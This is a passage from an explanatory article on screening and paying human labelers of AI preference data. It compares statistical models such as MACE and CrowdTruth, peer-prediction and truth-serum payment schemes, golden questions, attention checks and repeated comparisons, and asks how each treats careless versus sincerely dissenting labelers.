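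The model also assumes that a labeler's error rate is the same on every item with the same true answer. Dina is perfect on the facts and contrary on tone, but her error matrix averages the two, which makes her look like someone clicking at random. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid and Skene's model doesn't fit rating data well because it leaves out differences between items, and they add effects for difficulty, discrimination and guessing. These effects wouldn't help Dina, because software that labeled comparisons 5 to 8 as difficult would still count her answers to them as mistakes.

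If four more people with Dina's tastes joined the project, they would outvote the others on tone. The estimated answers to comparisons 5 to 8 would reverse, and the votes of Ana, Ben and Carla, rather than Dina's, would have no weight.

### MACE and personal spamming patterns

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model for finding people who give quick answers to maximize their pay. For each item, labeler $j$ either tries, with probability $\theta_j$, or spams. Anyone who tries gives the true answer. Anyone who spams draws from a personal pattern $\xi_j$, such as "always A" or "A and B equally often", which has nothing to do with the item. The chance that the labeler picks the true answer $l$ is therefore

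$$\theta_j + (1 - \theta_j)\,\xi_j(l)$$

Hovy and colleagues know that people who try still make mistakes. They left these mistakes out of their model so that it would have fewer quantities to estimate and be less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

With two options, the two entries in the spamming pattern add up to 1. Adding the match rates for true answers A and B therefore gives $1 + \theta_j$, so $\theta_j$ is the sum of the two match rates minus 1. For Ana, that is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For Erik, it is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and his spamming pattern is "always A". For Dina, it is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, and her pattern is an even split between A and B. MACE correctly models Erik as always answering A, but it models Dina as clicking at random.

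Milder dissent also lowers the score a lot. A dissenting labeler who matches 65% of both kinds of answer gets a $\theta$ of 0.30, as though they had spammed on 70% of the comparisons. A labeler who matches 85% gets 0.70. The model doesn't allow for a sincere labeler who reads a comparison carefully and comes to a different conclusion.

The score $\theta$ works well when there is a right answer. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three sets of crowd labels for which experts had supplied answers. In one, 164 people judged whether one text followed from another. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with $\theta$, compared with 0.78 for their average agreement with others. In a task about the meanings of words, the figures were 0.90 and 0.81. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects agreement for chance, had a correlation of only 0.13 with accuracy in that task because nearly everyone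 gave the same few answers.

They also simulated 20 labelers, up to ten of whom were right 95% of the time while the rest clicked at random or always chose the first option. MACE recovered the right answers with fewer good labelers than a majority vote needed. It handled the random clickers more easily than the labelers who always chose the first option, although *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) describes MACE as handling only people who always pick a favorite answer.

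Hovy and colleagues give a good reason not to judge a screening rule by whether it raises agreement. Removing the labeler who agrees least with the others always raises average agreement, however good that labeler's work is, and a company could repeat this until only one labeler was left. They therefore designed MACE to give labelers different weights and keep everyone. Fleisig and colleagues point out that other researchers have since used a cutoff on $\theta$ to exclude labelers.

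### Discounting disagreement on ambiguous items

Aroyo and Welty's work on disagreement led to a scoring system called CrowdTruth, which tries to avoid blaming labelers for ambiguous items. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, calculate the quality of labelers, items and answer options together, starting with a score of 1 for everything and repeating the calculation until the scores settle. An item's quality is the average agreement between pairs of people who judged it. A labeler's quality is the product of two averages:

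$$\text{worker quality} = (\text{agreement with the rest as a group}) \times (\text{agreement with each other person})$$

Both averages give more weight to high-quality items, so disagreeing on an ambiguous item lowers a labeler's score less. Labelers with higher scores also have more influence on everyone else's scores.

*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the discount with 20 workers. If 19 choose one label and one chooses another, the lone dissenter is penalized heavily. If the workers split evenly, each is penalized less. The weight of an item is the share of worker pairs that agree on it, which for a two-way choice is 0.90 in the 19–1 split and 0.47 in a 10–10 split. The lone dissenter disagrees with all 19 others, so the penalty is the full 0.90. A worker in the even split disagrees with 10 of the 19 others, so the penalty is 10/19 of 0.47, or 0.25,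 less than a third of the lone dissenter's.

In the example with five labelers, item quality is 1 for a unanimous comparison, 0.6 for a 4–1 split and 0.4 for a 3–2 split. Without the adjustment for answer options, one pass gives Ana, Ben and Carla a worker quality of about 0.75 each, and Dina and Erik about 0.39 each. The discount raises Dina's average agreement with others from 0.50 to 0.60, but it raises Erik's by the same amount.

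Dumitrache and colleagues hope that agreement between individuals will help to identify "communities of thought". It could, if a company looks at which labelers agree with each other, but the worker score averages a labeler's agreement with everyone else. If three people in a group of 20 share a taste that nobody else has, each of them agrees with only two of the other 19 on questions of taste. Their average agreement on those questions is then 11%, little better than the zero they would get if they agreed with nobody. A company that wants to protect small groups has to look for them before averaging.

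### Paying for answers that predict other people's

A company can try to make honest answers earn labelers the most money, instead of estimating who is reliable. Paying labelers when they match another labeler fails to do this when someone knows they are in a minority, because they can expect to earn more by giving the majority's answer.

Suppose labelers' own preferences influence their guesses about what others prefer. Those who prefer output A think 75% of other labelers prefer it too, while those who prefer B think 60% of others prefer A. If the company pays labelers for matching another labeler's answer, a labeler who prefers B does better by falsely reporting A, since they expect A to match 60% of the time and B only 40%.

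In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people for how well their answer predicts somebody else's. If a labeler reports A, the company forecasts a 75% chance that another labeler will choose A, and if the labeler reports B, it lowers that forecast to 60%. It then pays the labeler the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other labeler's choice, plus a constant to keep payments positive. A logarithmic payment is highest on average when the forecast matches what the labeler believes.

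For somebody who prefers B, an honest report earns an average of

$$0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.67$$

before the constant, whereas reporting A earns about −0.73. Somebody who prefers A earns about −0.56 by being honest and −0.61 by lying. If everyone else is honest, nobody gains by switching, which makes honesty an equilibrium. Dissenting labelers don't have to pretend to agree, although they expect to earn a little less.

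Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone reporting A without reading. In that case, each person earns $\ln 0.75$, or about −0.29, and anyone who switches to B earns $\ln 0.6$, or about −0.51, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone earns more this way than they would by being honest. The company also needs to know the 75% and the 60% in advance, which is unrealistic for outputs that a model has just written.

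### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need to know people's beliefs in advance by asking for them. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. Somebody who answers $k$ gets the score

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who answered $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term rewards "surprisingly common" answers, meaning those more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, since it is highest when the person's predictions $y_j$ equal the actual shares. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

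With the same beliefs as before, someone who prefers A expects 75% of people to choose it. They expect the average prediction for A to be lower, about 71%, because people who prefer B will predict only 60%. Someone who prefers B expects 40% of people to choose B and the average prediction for B to be about 30%. Each expects their preferred answer to be more common than people predict on average, so each expects to score best by giving it. Prelec's proof treats beliefs more carefully than this sketch and requires many respondents.

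A minority answer can therefore earn more than the majority's if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 35% of people prefer B, but the average prediction was 29%. People who answered B get about 0.17 from the first term, and people who answered A get about −0.07. If only 20% had preferred B, people who answered B would have got about −0.32, because the scheme penalizes answers that are rarer than predicted.

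MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts among its applications. Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used answers that were more common than people predicted to find the truth when most people are wrong. In the comparison about why the sky is blue, many labelers might miss the false claim about sunlight. Labelers who notice it may realize that others won't and predict many votes for the output that contains it, while those who miss it have no reason to predict many votes for the accurate output. If the accurate output then gets more votes than people predicted, somebody should check the facts. On a question of pure taste, the same result shows only that people misjudged how others would vote.

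The scheme is hard to use on a large preference dataset because many people have to answer each comparison, and everyone has to make a prediction as well as a choice. An individual's score on a single comparison also depends heavily on other people's predictions, so a low score is poor grounds for dismissing someone.

Answering without reading can also still be an equilibrium. If everyone answers A and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone scores zero. When $\alpha = 1$, the average score is always zero, whether people are honest or not, so labelers as a group lose nothing by skipping the reading. Answering differently from everyone else doesn't necessarily help either. If the software counts a prediction of 0% as 1%, and one person in 1,000 answers B, that person gets $\ln(0.001/0.01)$, or −2.3, from the first term.

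### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) addressed the problem of identical answers by using several tasks at once. Their mechanism rewards two people for agreeing on a comparison that both judged, and subtracts the same amount if one person's answer on a second comparison matches the other's answer on a third. If everyone always answers A, their answers match in both cases, so they earn $1 - 1 = 0$. People who click at random match half the time in both cases and also earn nothing on average. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to questions with more than two answers by rewarding pairs of answers that occur together more often than by chance.

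Honest labelers can earn a positive average score. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons. If A and B are right equally often, two such labelers' answers to different comparisons would match half the time, so their average score would be $0.73 - 0.50 = 0.23$.

This doesn't help Dina. She agrees with Ana on half of the comparisons they share, and their answers to different comparisons would also match half the time, so she earns nothing when the company pairs her with Ana. Erik earns nothing with Ana either. Dina would earn as much as Ana and Ben do when paired with each other if the company paired her with someone who shared her tastes, so her pay depends on how common those tastes are.

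The mechanism can also reward shortcuts. If every labeler picks the longer output, their answers always match on shared comparisons but match only half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50 each, more than twice as much as the honest labelers. Shuffling the order of the outputs for each person would stop labelers from coordinating on the left-hand option, but not on the longer one. Under this payment rule, the habit of picking the longest option, which Scale AI noticed in 2019, could have been the best-paid strategy as well as the fastest.

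### What a little trusted judgment buys

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, assume only that a fraction $\alpha$ of raters are reliable. The others can be in the majority and can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. By contrast, peer prediction schemes usually assume that people respond rationally to payments, and models like Dawid and Skene's assume that errors follow a statistical pattern.

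A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, say the top half. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are better, so they should form one large cluster with similar ratings. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The manager personally rates a few randomly chosen items and trusts the cluster whose ratings fit best.

Any two raters have probably judged no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by finding a simple pattern in the whole table, in which many people's lists of top items are nearly the same. It then scores each person's completed list against the manager's ratings and averages the best-scoring lists.

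Let $\beta$ be the fraction of items the manager wants and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss of average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\ \text{per rater} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for the manager}$$

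When there are as many items as raters, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, so a manager with ten times as many items and raters would have no more work to do.

The theorem's weak point is how much work it requires from each rater. Suppose 40% of the raters are reliable and a manager wants to find the top half of the items with a loss of 0.1. If the constant factors that the theorem leaves out were 1, the manager would need to provide about 780 ratings and each rater 312,500. InstructGPT's labelers covered about 800 requests each. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. The result is best read as proof that a small amount of trusted judgment can be enough, rather than as a practical procedure.

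The result also depends on what "reliable" means. Reliable raters must make independent errors, and when the manager thinks one item is substantially better than another, they must tend to think so too. If ratings are simply good or bad, they only need to match the manager 60% of the time, although the guaranteed loss then rises to $6\varepsilon$. But a sincere group with the opposite tastes doesn't count as reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues write that if raters fail this condition, "it is not clear that they should even be called reliable". That makes sense for grading homework, where the teacher's standard is the one that matters, but for preference data it means the method finds the people who agree with the manager, whether or not they are honest.

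### What votes alone can't reveal

Steinhardt and colleagues also explain why the manager's ratings are necessary when reliable raters are in the minority. Dishonest raters could copy the whole pattern of reliable ratings but apply it to different items. The two groups would then be equally consistent, and nothing in their ratings would show which one was honest.

Preference data has the same problem even when the suspicious group is small. Suppose that 30 out of 100 labelers always prefer an answer that tells the user to see a doctor over one that gives medical advice directly. They may sincerely think that caution is better, or a company that sells medical appointments may have paid them. If both explanations predict the same votes, Bayes' rule gives

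$$\frac{P(\text{paid} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{paid})}{P(\text{sincere})} \times 1$$

The votes don't change the odds between the two explanations, and collecting more of the same votes doesn't help. Any scoring formula that uses only the votes must give both groups the same score. A method can favor one explanation only by adding an assumption, such as that most people are accurate or that sincere people agree.

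A company therefore needs information from outside the votes, and the kind it needs depends on which labelers it wants to tell apart. Known answers can separate Dina from Erik. If the company checks the facts in comparisons 1 to 4 and scores people only on those, Dina gets all four right and Erik gets two, though a real test would need more items. Scoring only the items the company can check matters. MACE lets users supply known answers for some items but still estimates the rest from the votes, so Dina's answers on tone would still count against her and her $\theta$ would stay at zero.

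Questions with known answers wouldn't expose the paid group in the medical example, because its members could read carefully and get every fact right. Records of how people worked might expose them, for example if many accounts shared a payment address or submitted identical answers within seconds of one another. Written reasons or interviews could also help, although people can rehearse a reason.

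The company could also give the same comparisons to a separately recruited group that has had no chance to coordinate with the first. If about 30% of them also prefer the cautious answer, the preference is probably real, and the company has little reason to exclude anyone for it. If hardly any do, the company should investigate, but it shouldn't treat the difference as proof of bad faith, because the two groups may come from different countries or professions.

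## Experiments on golden questions, attention checks and repeated comparisons

Benchmark tasks, attention checks and repeated comparisons can provide some of the evidence that votes alone can't. The few experiments on paid labelers suggest that people who fail a clear benchmark task do somewhat worse work than people who pass, but still answer most questions well. These experiments used questions with fairly clear answers, so they are more informative about careless labelers than about those who honestly disagree.

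### Paying a bonus for passing

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models quality control as a question of how to pay labelers. A company hires a labeler for a large batch of comparisons but can check only $n$ of the answers. It announces a base salary and a bonus, and the labeler then decides how hard to work. The company can't observe the labeler's effort, so it estimates effort from the $n$ answers and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test. Economists call this a principal-agent model, with the company as principal and the labeler as agent.

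In one version of the model, effort is the share $\theta$ of comparisons that the labeler reads properly. On the rest, the labeler flips a coin. If a careful reader matches the stored answer with probability $q$, the labeler's match rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The company estimates $\theta$ from the labeler's score. If careful readers are right 95% of the time and a labeler gets 17 of 20 benchmark tasks right, the most likely value of $\theta$ is about 0.78.

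In the model, labelers dislike effort and are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble with the same average payout. If a hard-working labeler can lose the bonus through bad luck, the company has to offer more money to make the job worth taking. The paper compares the company's position with an ideal one in which it could observe effort and pay for it directly.

More checking brings the company closer to this ideal, but surprisingly slowly, because labelers can relax as the test becomes more reliable. If their accuracy stayed fixed above the pass mark, their risk of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and careful readers match 95% of the stored answers. A labeler who reads only four comparisons in five and guesses on the rest will match 86%, and will pass a test of 20 tasks 86% of the time and a test of 100 tasks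 96% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, a labeler could skip reading more than a quarter of the comparisons and still pass 99% of the time.

The company can respond by raising the pass mark. To get the effort it wants, it has to keep the mark close to the score expected from that effort, so some hard-working labelers will fail by chance. The paper proves that, with $n$ tasks, their risk of failing shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, and that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate. By that formula, going from 20 tasks to 100 cuts the risk by a factor of less than three.

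If the company pays for each right answer instead, the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. The pass-or-fail bonus still has an advantage, according to the paper, because it gives the company clearer control over how hard people work. However, payment per answer penalizes dissenting labelers much less. Someone who matches 65% of the stored answers would almost never earn a bonus that requires 80 right answers out of 100, but with per-answer pay would earn about three-quarters as much as someone who matches 85%.

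### Choosing near-certain questions

The company's estimate measures effort only if careful people give the same answers. Otherwise a labeler who disagrees with the others gets a low $\theta$, as with MACE, so the paper recommends benchmark tasks with near-certain answers. Its example of a task to avoid is a comparison of two histories of the bed. Both run from simple platforms or mats to adjustable beds, and it's hard to say which is better.

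Benchmark tasks also need to look like the rest of the work, because the model uses effort on the $n$ checked answers as a measure of effort on the whole batch.

The researchers use a reward model to find suitable tasks in ordinary preference data. If the model gives a probability $p$ that people prefer the first output, the comparison's certainty score is $2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which is 0 for an even split and close to 1 for an obvious choice. The comparisons with the highest scores become candidates, and human experts can remove any bad ones. The candidates resemble the real work because they come from the same data.

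The researchers checked this method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model picked the recorded winner more than 90% of the time among the 10% of comparisons with the highest certainty. Two other reward models gave similar results. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4 rather than people, so agreement there is weak evidence about human preferences.

Even with 90% agreement, two tasks in a test of 20 could be disputed. A reward model also learns mainly from the majority, so it can predict the result of a comparison with near certainty even when a small group would consistently disagree. If a company uses such comparisons to screen the labelers for its next reward model, that group will have even less influence on the next set of benchmark tasks. Experts can prevent this by keeping only the comparisons in which the losing output has a fault that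 anyone would recognize.

### A trial with 90 labelers

The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific. Each person saw nine requests, most of them risky, each with two responses, and picked the response that was less likely to harm or offend. Two of the nine pairs were benchmark tasks, for which a reward model put the probability of the preferred response above 0.9999. The other seven measured the quality of people's work and also had fairly clear answers, with probabilities above 0.9.

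For 45 participants, the two benchmark tasks looked like all the others. For the other 45, the researchers turned the same two tasks into attention checks by adding an instruction to select a particular response. The researchers told all 90 participants that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

The table gives the average accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

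| Type of check | People who passed both | People who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking benchmark tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking tasks are better at identifying careful labelers. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The two differences are only about 4 points apart, which is less than a third of a question per person, and they report no significance test. If we treat every answer as an independent draw, the standard error of that gap is at least about 5 points, so a second trial could easily reverse the order.

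The instructed checks were also poorly designed. One followed a request for ways to make an ex feel bad on social media. As printed in the paper, the added instruction was to select the response that recommends hurtful comments, although the labelers' task was to pick the safer one, so a labeler who followed the main instructions would have failed. In the other printed check, the instruction was to select the response that was safer anyway, so a labeler who overlooked the instruction could have passed. Survey researchers are familiar with such problems, and the paper cites a 2022 article by Silber and colleagues on false positives in instructed checks.

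Two tasks are also far fewer than the few tens to a hundred that the paper recommends. A person who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time, while a careful labeler with 95% accuracy misses at least one about 10% of the time.

People who failed a benchmark task or an instructed check still picked the recorded answer on more than four-fifths of the ordinary pairs, which may be the most useful result. If those who passed are the standard for careful work, then under the coin-flip model, people who failed a benchmark task read about 74% of the pairs carefully, and people who failed an instructed check about 83%. A company that dismissed them would lose many good labels, which fits OpenAI's 2020 finding that leaving out weaker labelers did not improve its reward model.

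Some of their remaining "errors" may have been reasonable choices, since a sincere labeler could pick either response. In one ordinary pair, both responses suggest ways to shame a political opponent during a debate. In another, a user wants to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response insists there is no legal way to do so, and the other mentions public-domain works alongside more doubtful methods. The researchers didn't ask about matters such as tone or length, so their trial can't show how many dissenting labelers the benchmark tasks would wrongly exclude.

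### Asking the same question twice

Several of the same researchers had earlier proposed a check that needs no answer key. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each labeler some comparisons twice and counting how often the two answers match, which they call self-consistency monitoring. This check does not penalize stable minority tastes. Dina, who liked the opposite tone from everyone else in the earlier example, would give the same answers both times and pass.

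The usual alternative is to have an expert judge a sample of the labeler's comparisons and count how often the two agree. Suppose again that a labeler reads a share of the comparisons carefully, now written $\eta$, and flips a coin on the rest. Under either method, the chance that two answers match is

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative each check is. For repeated comparisons, $c = 1 - \delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful labeler changes their answer. For expert checks, $c$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful labeler and the expert prefer the first output. If careful people split evenly on every comparison, $c$ is zero, and the company learns nothing from the expert's answers.

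Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers an expert would have to check to distinguish fully careful labelers from those who are careful on, say, 80% of comparisons. There are two possible errors, passing a careless labeler and failing a careful one. The sum of their probabilities can't be lower than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

where $D$ measures how different the two kinds of labeler's answers are on average. If 80% of careful people would pick the same output on every comparison, $D$ is only about 0.01. The two error rates then add up to at least 18% after 100 checks and at least 2.5% after 300.

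On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 answers. The fourth consisted mostly of clear comparisons and required far fewer. These figures are optimistic because they assume the expert knows how the whole population would split on each comparison. If a labeler judges 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would have to check a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling instead.

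Repeated comparisons can need far fewer checks, but only if careful people rarely change their minds. The table below applies the agreement formula to the same task to show approximately how many checks keep each kind of error to 5%.

| Second answer comes from | Agreement if fully careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same labeler, who changes 1% of careful answers | 99% | 89% | 60 |
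| The same labeler, who changes 10% | 90% | 82% | 200 |
| The same labeler, who changes 32% | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
| An expert, when 90% of people prefer the same output | 82% | 76% | 440 |
| An expert, when 70% of people prefer the same output | 58% | 56% | 10,000 |

Liu and colleagues simulated their labelers. In their main calculations of the company's payoff, a careful labeler changes only 1% of answers. Real people may be much less consistent. In the small study that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes, people repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days, the rate in the third row. A company could shorten the interval between the two showings, but labelers might then repeat their earlier answers from memory.

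A more serious weakness is that the model treats careless answers as coin flips, although careless labelers often follow a rule. A labeler who always picks the longer output gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated, and so gets a perfect score, higher than an honest labeler would get. A labeler who always clicks the left-hand output also gets a perfect score if the outputs appear in the same order both times. Swapping the order catches this labeler, whose answers then contradict each other on every comparison, but it doesn't catch someone who picks the longer output.

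In their analysis of expert checks, Liu and colleagues note that poor work is easier to detect when it follows a predictable pattern. But a predictable pattern makes repeated comparisons easier to pass. An under-qualified labeler who misreads the same technical term twice will also pass, as will someone a company has paid to favor its products. Repeated comparisons are therefore a good way to detect random answers, but not most other problems.

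Repeating comparisons can also penalize conscientious labelers who waver over close calls. A company could reduce this problem by asking labelers how strongly they prefer an output and repeating only the comparisons where their preference was strong. To catch labelers who take shortcuts, it would also have to add benchmark tasks on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Consistency matters for bonuses too. In the pay model that Liu and colleagues build on these checks, the company's loss depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much each check reveals about effort:

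$$\frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

Suppose the company wants labelers to be careful on 90% of comparisons. The formula gives about 4.3 if careful people change 1% of their answers, but about 0.14 if they change 32%. In the second case, the company would need about 30 times as many repeated comparisons to get the same result.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if a company pays labelers in proportion to the share of their answers that match, its loss shrinks as fast as under any other payment scheme. This result depends on the coin-flip assumption, because the payment also rewards labelers who use a consistent shortcut.

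### Asking for reasons

Rechecking labels can be more informative if labelers also have to justify their answers. The VariErr project (2024) had labelers explain their answers and later judge the explanations, to distinguish errors from real variation.

In the comparison about why the sky is blue, a labeler might pick Output B and write that it is short and accurate. That labeler would probably withdraw the explanation after reading someone else's note that sunlight takes eight minutes to arrive, not eight seconds. A dissenting labeler who wrote that the child will forget the figure anyway could stand by their choice after reading the same note. A benchmark gate would mark both labelers wrong, but their responses to the note would show which answer was a mistake.

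Writing an explanation takes much longer than clicking, so a company is unlikely to want one for every comparison. It could ask for one when a labeler misses a benchmark task, and use the reply to decide whether the labeler or the task is at fault. This offers little protection against a malicious labeler who can write a convincing reason.

### Showing labelers their mistakes

A company can also reveal the stored answer once a labeler has responded. In 2021, Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this approach, called visible gold, on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants drew a box around every face in photographs that each contained 1 to 14 faces. The researchers scored each box from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped with the correct one, and scored each missed face as zero.

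The average score was 73.7 without feedback and 75.5 when about one photograph in five was a test and participants saw their errors immediately afterwards. Putting all the tests at the start gave almost the same average, but the quality of participants' work declined as they went on, while it held steady when the tests continued. This is a reason not to rely on an entrance test alone.

The best version reached 79.3. It tested people often at first and less often later, gave them another test after a poor result, and showed their current average and quality tier at the top of the page. It also paid bonuses and blocked anyone who failed three tests in a row and had a low overall average. Because the researchers introduced all these changes together, it's unclear how much learning, incentives and removing people each contributed to the gain.

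Many participants in the visible-gold groups left after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues considered this a good sign because it suggested that the quality checks had deterred some people. Honest participants who disliked being graded may also have left.

Bonuses were less effective than one might expect from the pay models. People offered a bonus for accurate work averaged 74.7, while people warned that they could lose future tasks for poor work averaged 75.5, which was not a significant difference. Another group averaged only 59.5 when the researchers paid a very low base rate and later added a bonus for each additional face labeled correctly. The researchers suspect that people were unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed payment, whereas a principal-agent model assumes that labelers believe the company's offer.

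All participants had already qualified for this kind of work. The researchers left out statues and cartoon characters to avoid ambiguous faces, but preference comparisons are rarely so clear. If a company gives feedback on a contested comparison, it teaches labelers to choose what the company prefers, as OpenAI did deliberately in 2020. Feedback on clear factual errors would be safer, and a company could use it to help under-qualified labelers improve instead of excluding them.

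Showing labelers the stored answers also lets those who disagree report a bad answer key, which they can't do if they never learn which questions were tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend letting labelers flag flawed questions so that the company can remove them. However, visible answers are easier for labelers to share.

### Who fails the checks

Even a check that has nothing to do with taste can exclude more people from one group than from another. For example, people working in a second language are more likely to miss an instruction buried in a long paragraph. Neither experiment on paid labelers measured such effects. Hettiachchi and colleagues did not collect demographic information, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* leaves for future research the question of which characteristics make people less committed.

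Excluding labelers who fail an attention check could change the makeup of a sample. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 labelers grew up speaking English and 200 learned it later. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second fail the check, 720 and 140 people remain, and the second group's share falls from 20% to 16%. If 60% of the native speakers and 30% of the later learners prefer output A, its overall share rises from 54% to 55%, which few companies would notice.

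Repeated checks have a larger effect. If labelers have to pass four such checks, and their results on each are independent, about 525 native speakers and 48 others remain. The smaller group now makes up 8% of the labelers, and A's share is 57%. That share has still moved by only three points, but the company has lost three-quarters of the people who could have shown what the smaller group prefers.

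Some of these exclusions could be justified, because a labeler who can't follow an instruction in English may also misunderstand the outputs. But an older or less educated person may be unfamiliar with trick questions and still be able to judge an answer. To test whether the attention check excludes capable labelers, a company could give benchmark tasks about facts to people who failed it and to people from the same group who passed. If both do equally well, the check is excluding people for something that doesn't affect their work.

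Survey results would apply only partly to preference labeling. Labelers spend hours reading long outputs, so language skill matters more to their work than to a short questionnaire. Wrongly excluding a labeler also loses more data than wrongly excluding a survey respondent, because the project loses every comparison the labeler would have judged later rather than one set of responses.

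## What filtering removes from collected data

A company can also screen labelers after they finish, by removing labelers or individual comparisons that look unreliable. Researchers can then compare the full and filtered data to see whom the filter removes and whether training on the filtered data produces a better model.

### Two datasets with a list of spammers

Checking whom a filter removes requires data in which somebody has already identified the bad labelers, and such data are rare. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Most of the others had no list of spammers or no longer included the spammers' answers, and in a few, only one person had been removed.

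The first of the two, DICES-350, records opinions about harmful language in conversations with AI. All 123 participants judged the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators marked 19 participants as spammers. The second is a survey in which 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of crowd work. Its creators marked 40 workers as spammers. Both datasets are meant to record a range of opinions, so a filter that removes unusual ones defeats their purpose.

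Fleisig and colleagues gave every labeler four scores: MACE's estimate of how often the labeler tries, CrowdTruth's worker quality score, the labeler's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else, and a random number as a baseline. For each score, they removed more and more of the lowest-scoring labelers and compared those removed with the spam list.

It is hard to do better than removing nobody. If a company keeps all 123 people in DICES-350, it is right about the 104 genuine labelers, or 85% of the total. If it removes $k$ people, of whom $s$ are spammers, it is right about

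$$\frac{104 + 2s - k}{123}$$

of them. This is an improvement only if more than half of the people removed are spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met that standard as long as they removed fewer than 10% of labelers. They did best at 2–4%, which is between two and five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

On the survey data, no method at any cutoff did better than removing nobody, so at least half of the people removed were always genuine workers. The data included 40 spammers, and a company that removed the 40 lowest scorers would have lost at least 20 genuine workers and kept at least 20 spammers.

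This measure treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which won't suit every company. Fleisig and colleagues also measured how far the average answer to each item moved from the genuine labelers' average. On the survey data, removing up to 5% of people made little difference, but removing more made the averages less accurate. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased the error in these averages much faster than the other methods did. It also reduced the variety of answers the most, although its designers wanted to avoid penalizing people for disagreeing on ambiguous items.

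Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of labelers. This leaves most of the spam in place. Even if all five people removed from DICES-350 were spammers, 14 of its 19 spammers would remain. That may be acceptable if the spammers' answers look much like everyone else's, as most of them did.

### Spammers who are too consistent

Fleisig and colleagues compared each person's score with the entropy of their answers, which measures how varied the answers are. Most spammers fell well within the genuine labelers' range on both measures. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy, meaning their answers were less random than those of genuine labelers. MACE caught many of these low-entropy spammers, while CrowdTruth caught only some.

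The researchers then created artificial random spammers, who chose answers by chance, and fixed spammers, who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. All three methods were good at finding random spammers and did best when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers. With fixed spammers, MACE was perfect on DICES-350, but every other result was worse than removing nobody. MACE failed on the survey because most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so somebody who always gave that answer appeared to be always right.

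A small calculation shows how a fixed spammer can look better than an honest labeler. Suppose that on every item 60% of genuine labelers answer "no", 25% answer "yes" and 15% are unsure. If their answers are independent, two of them agree with probability

$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.45$$

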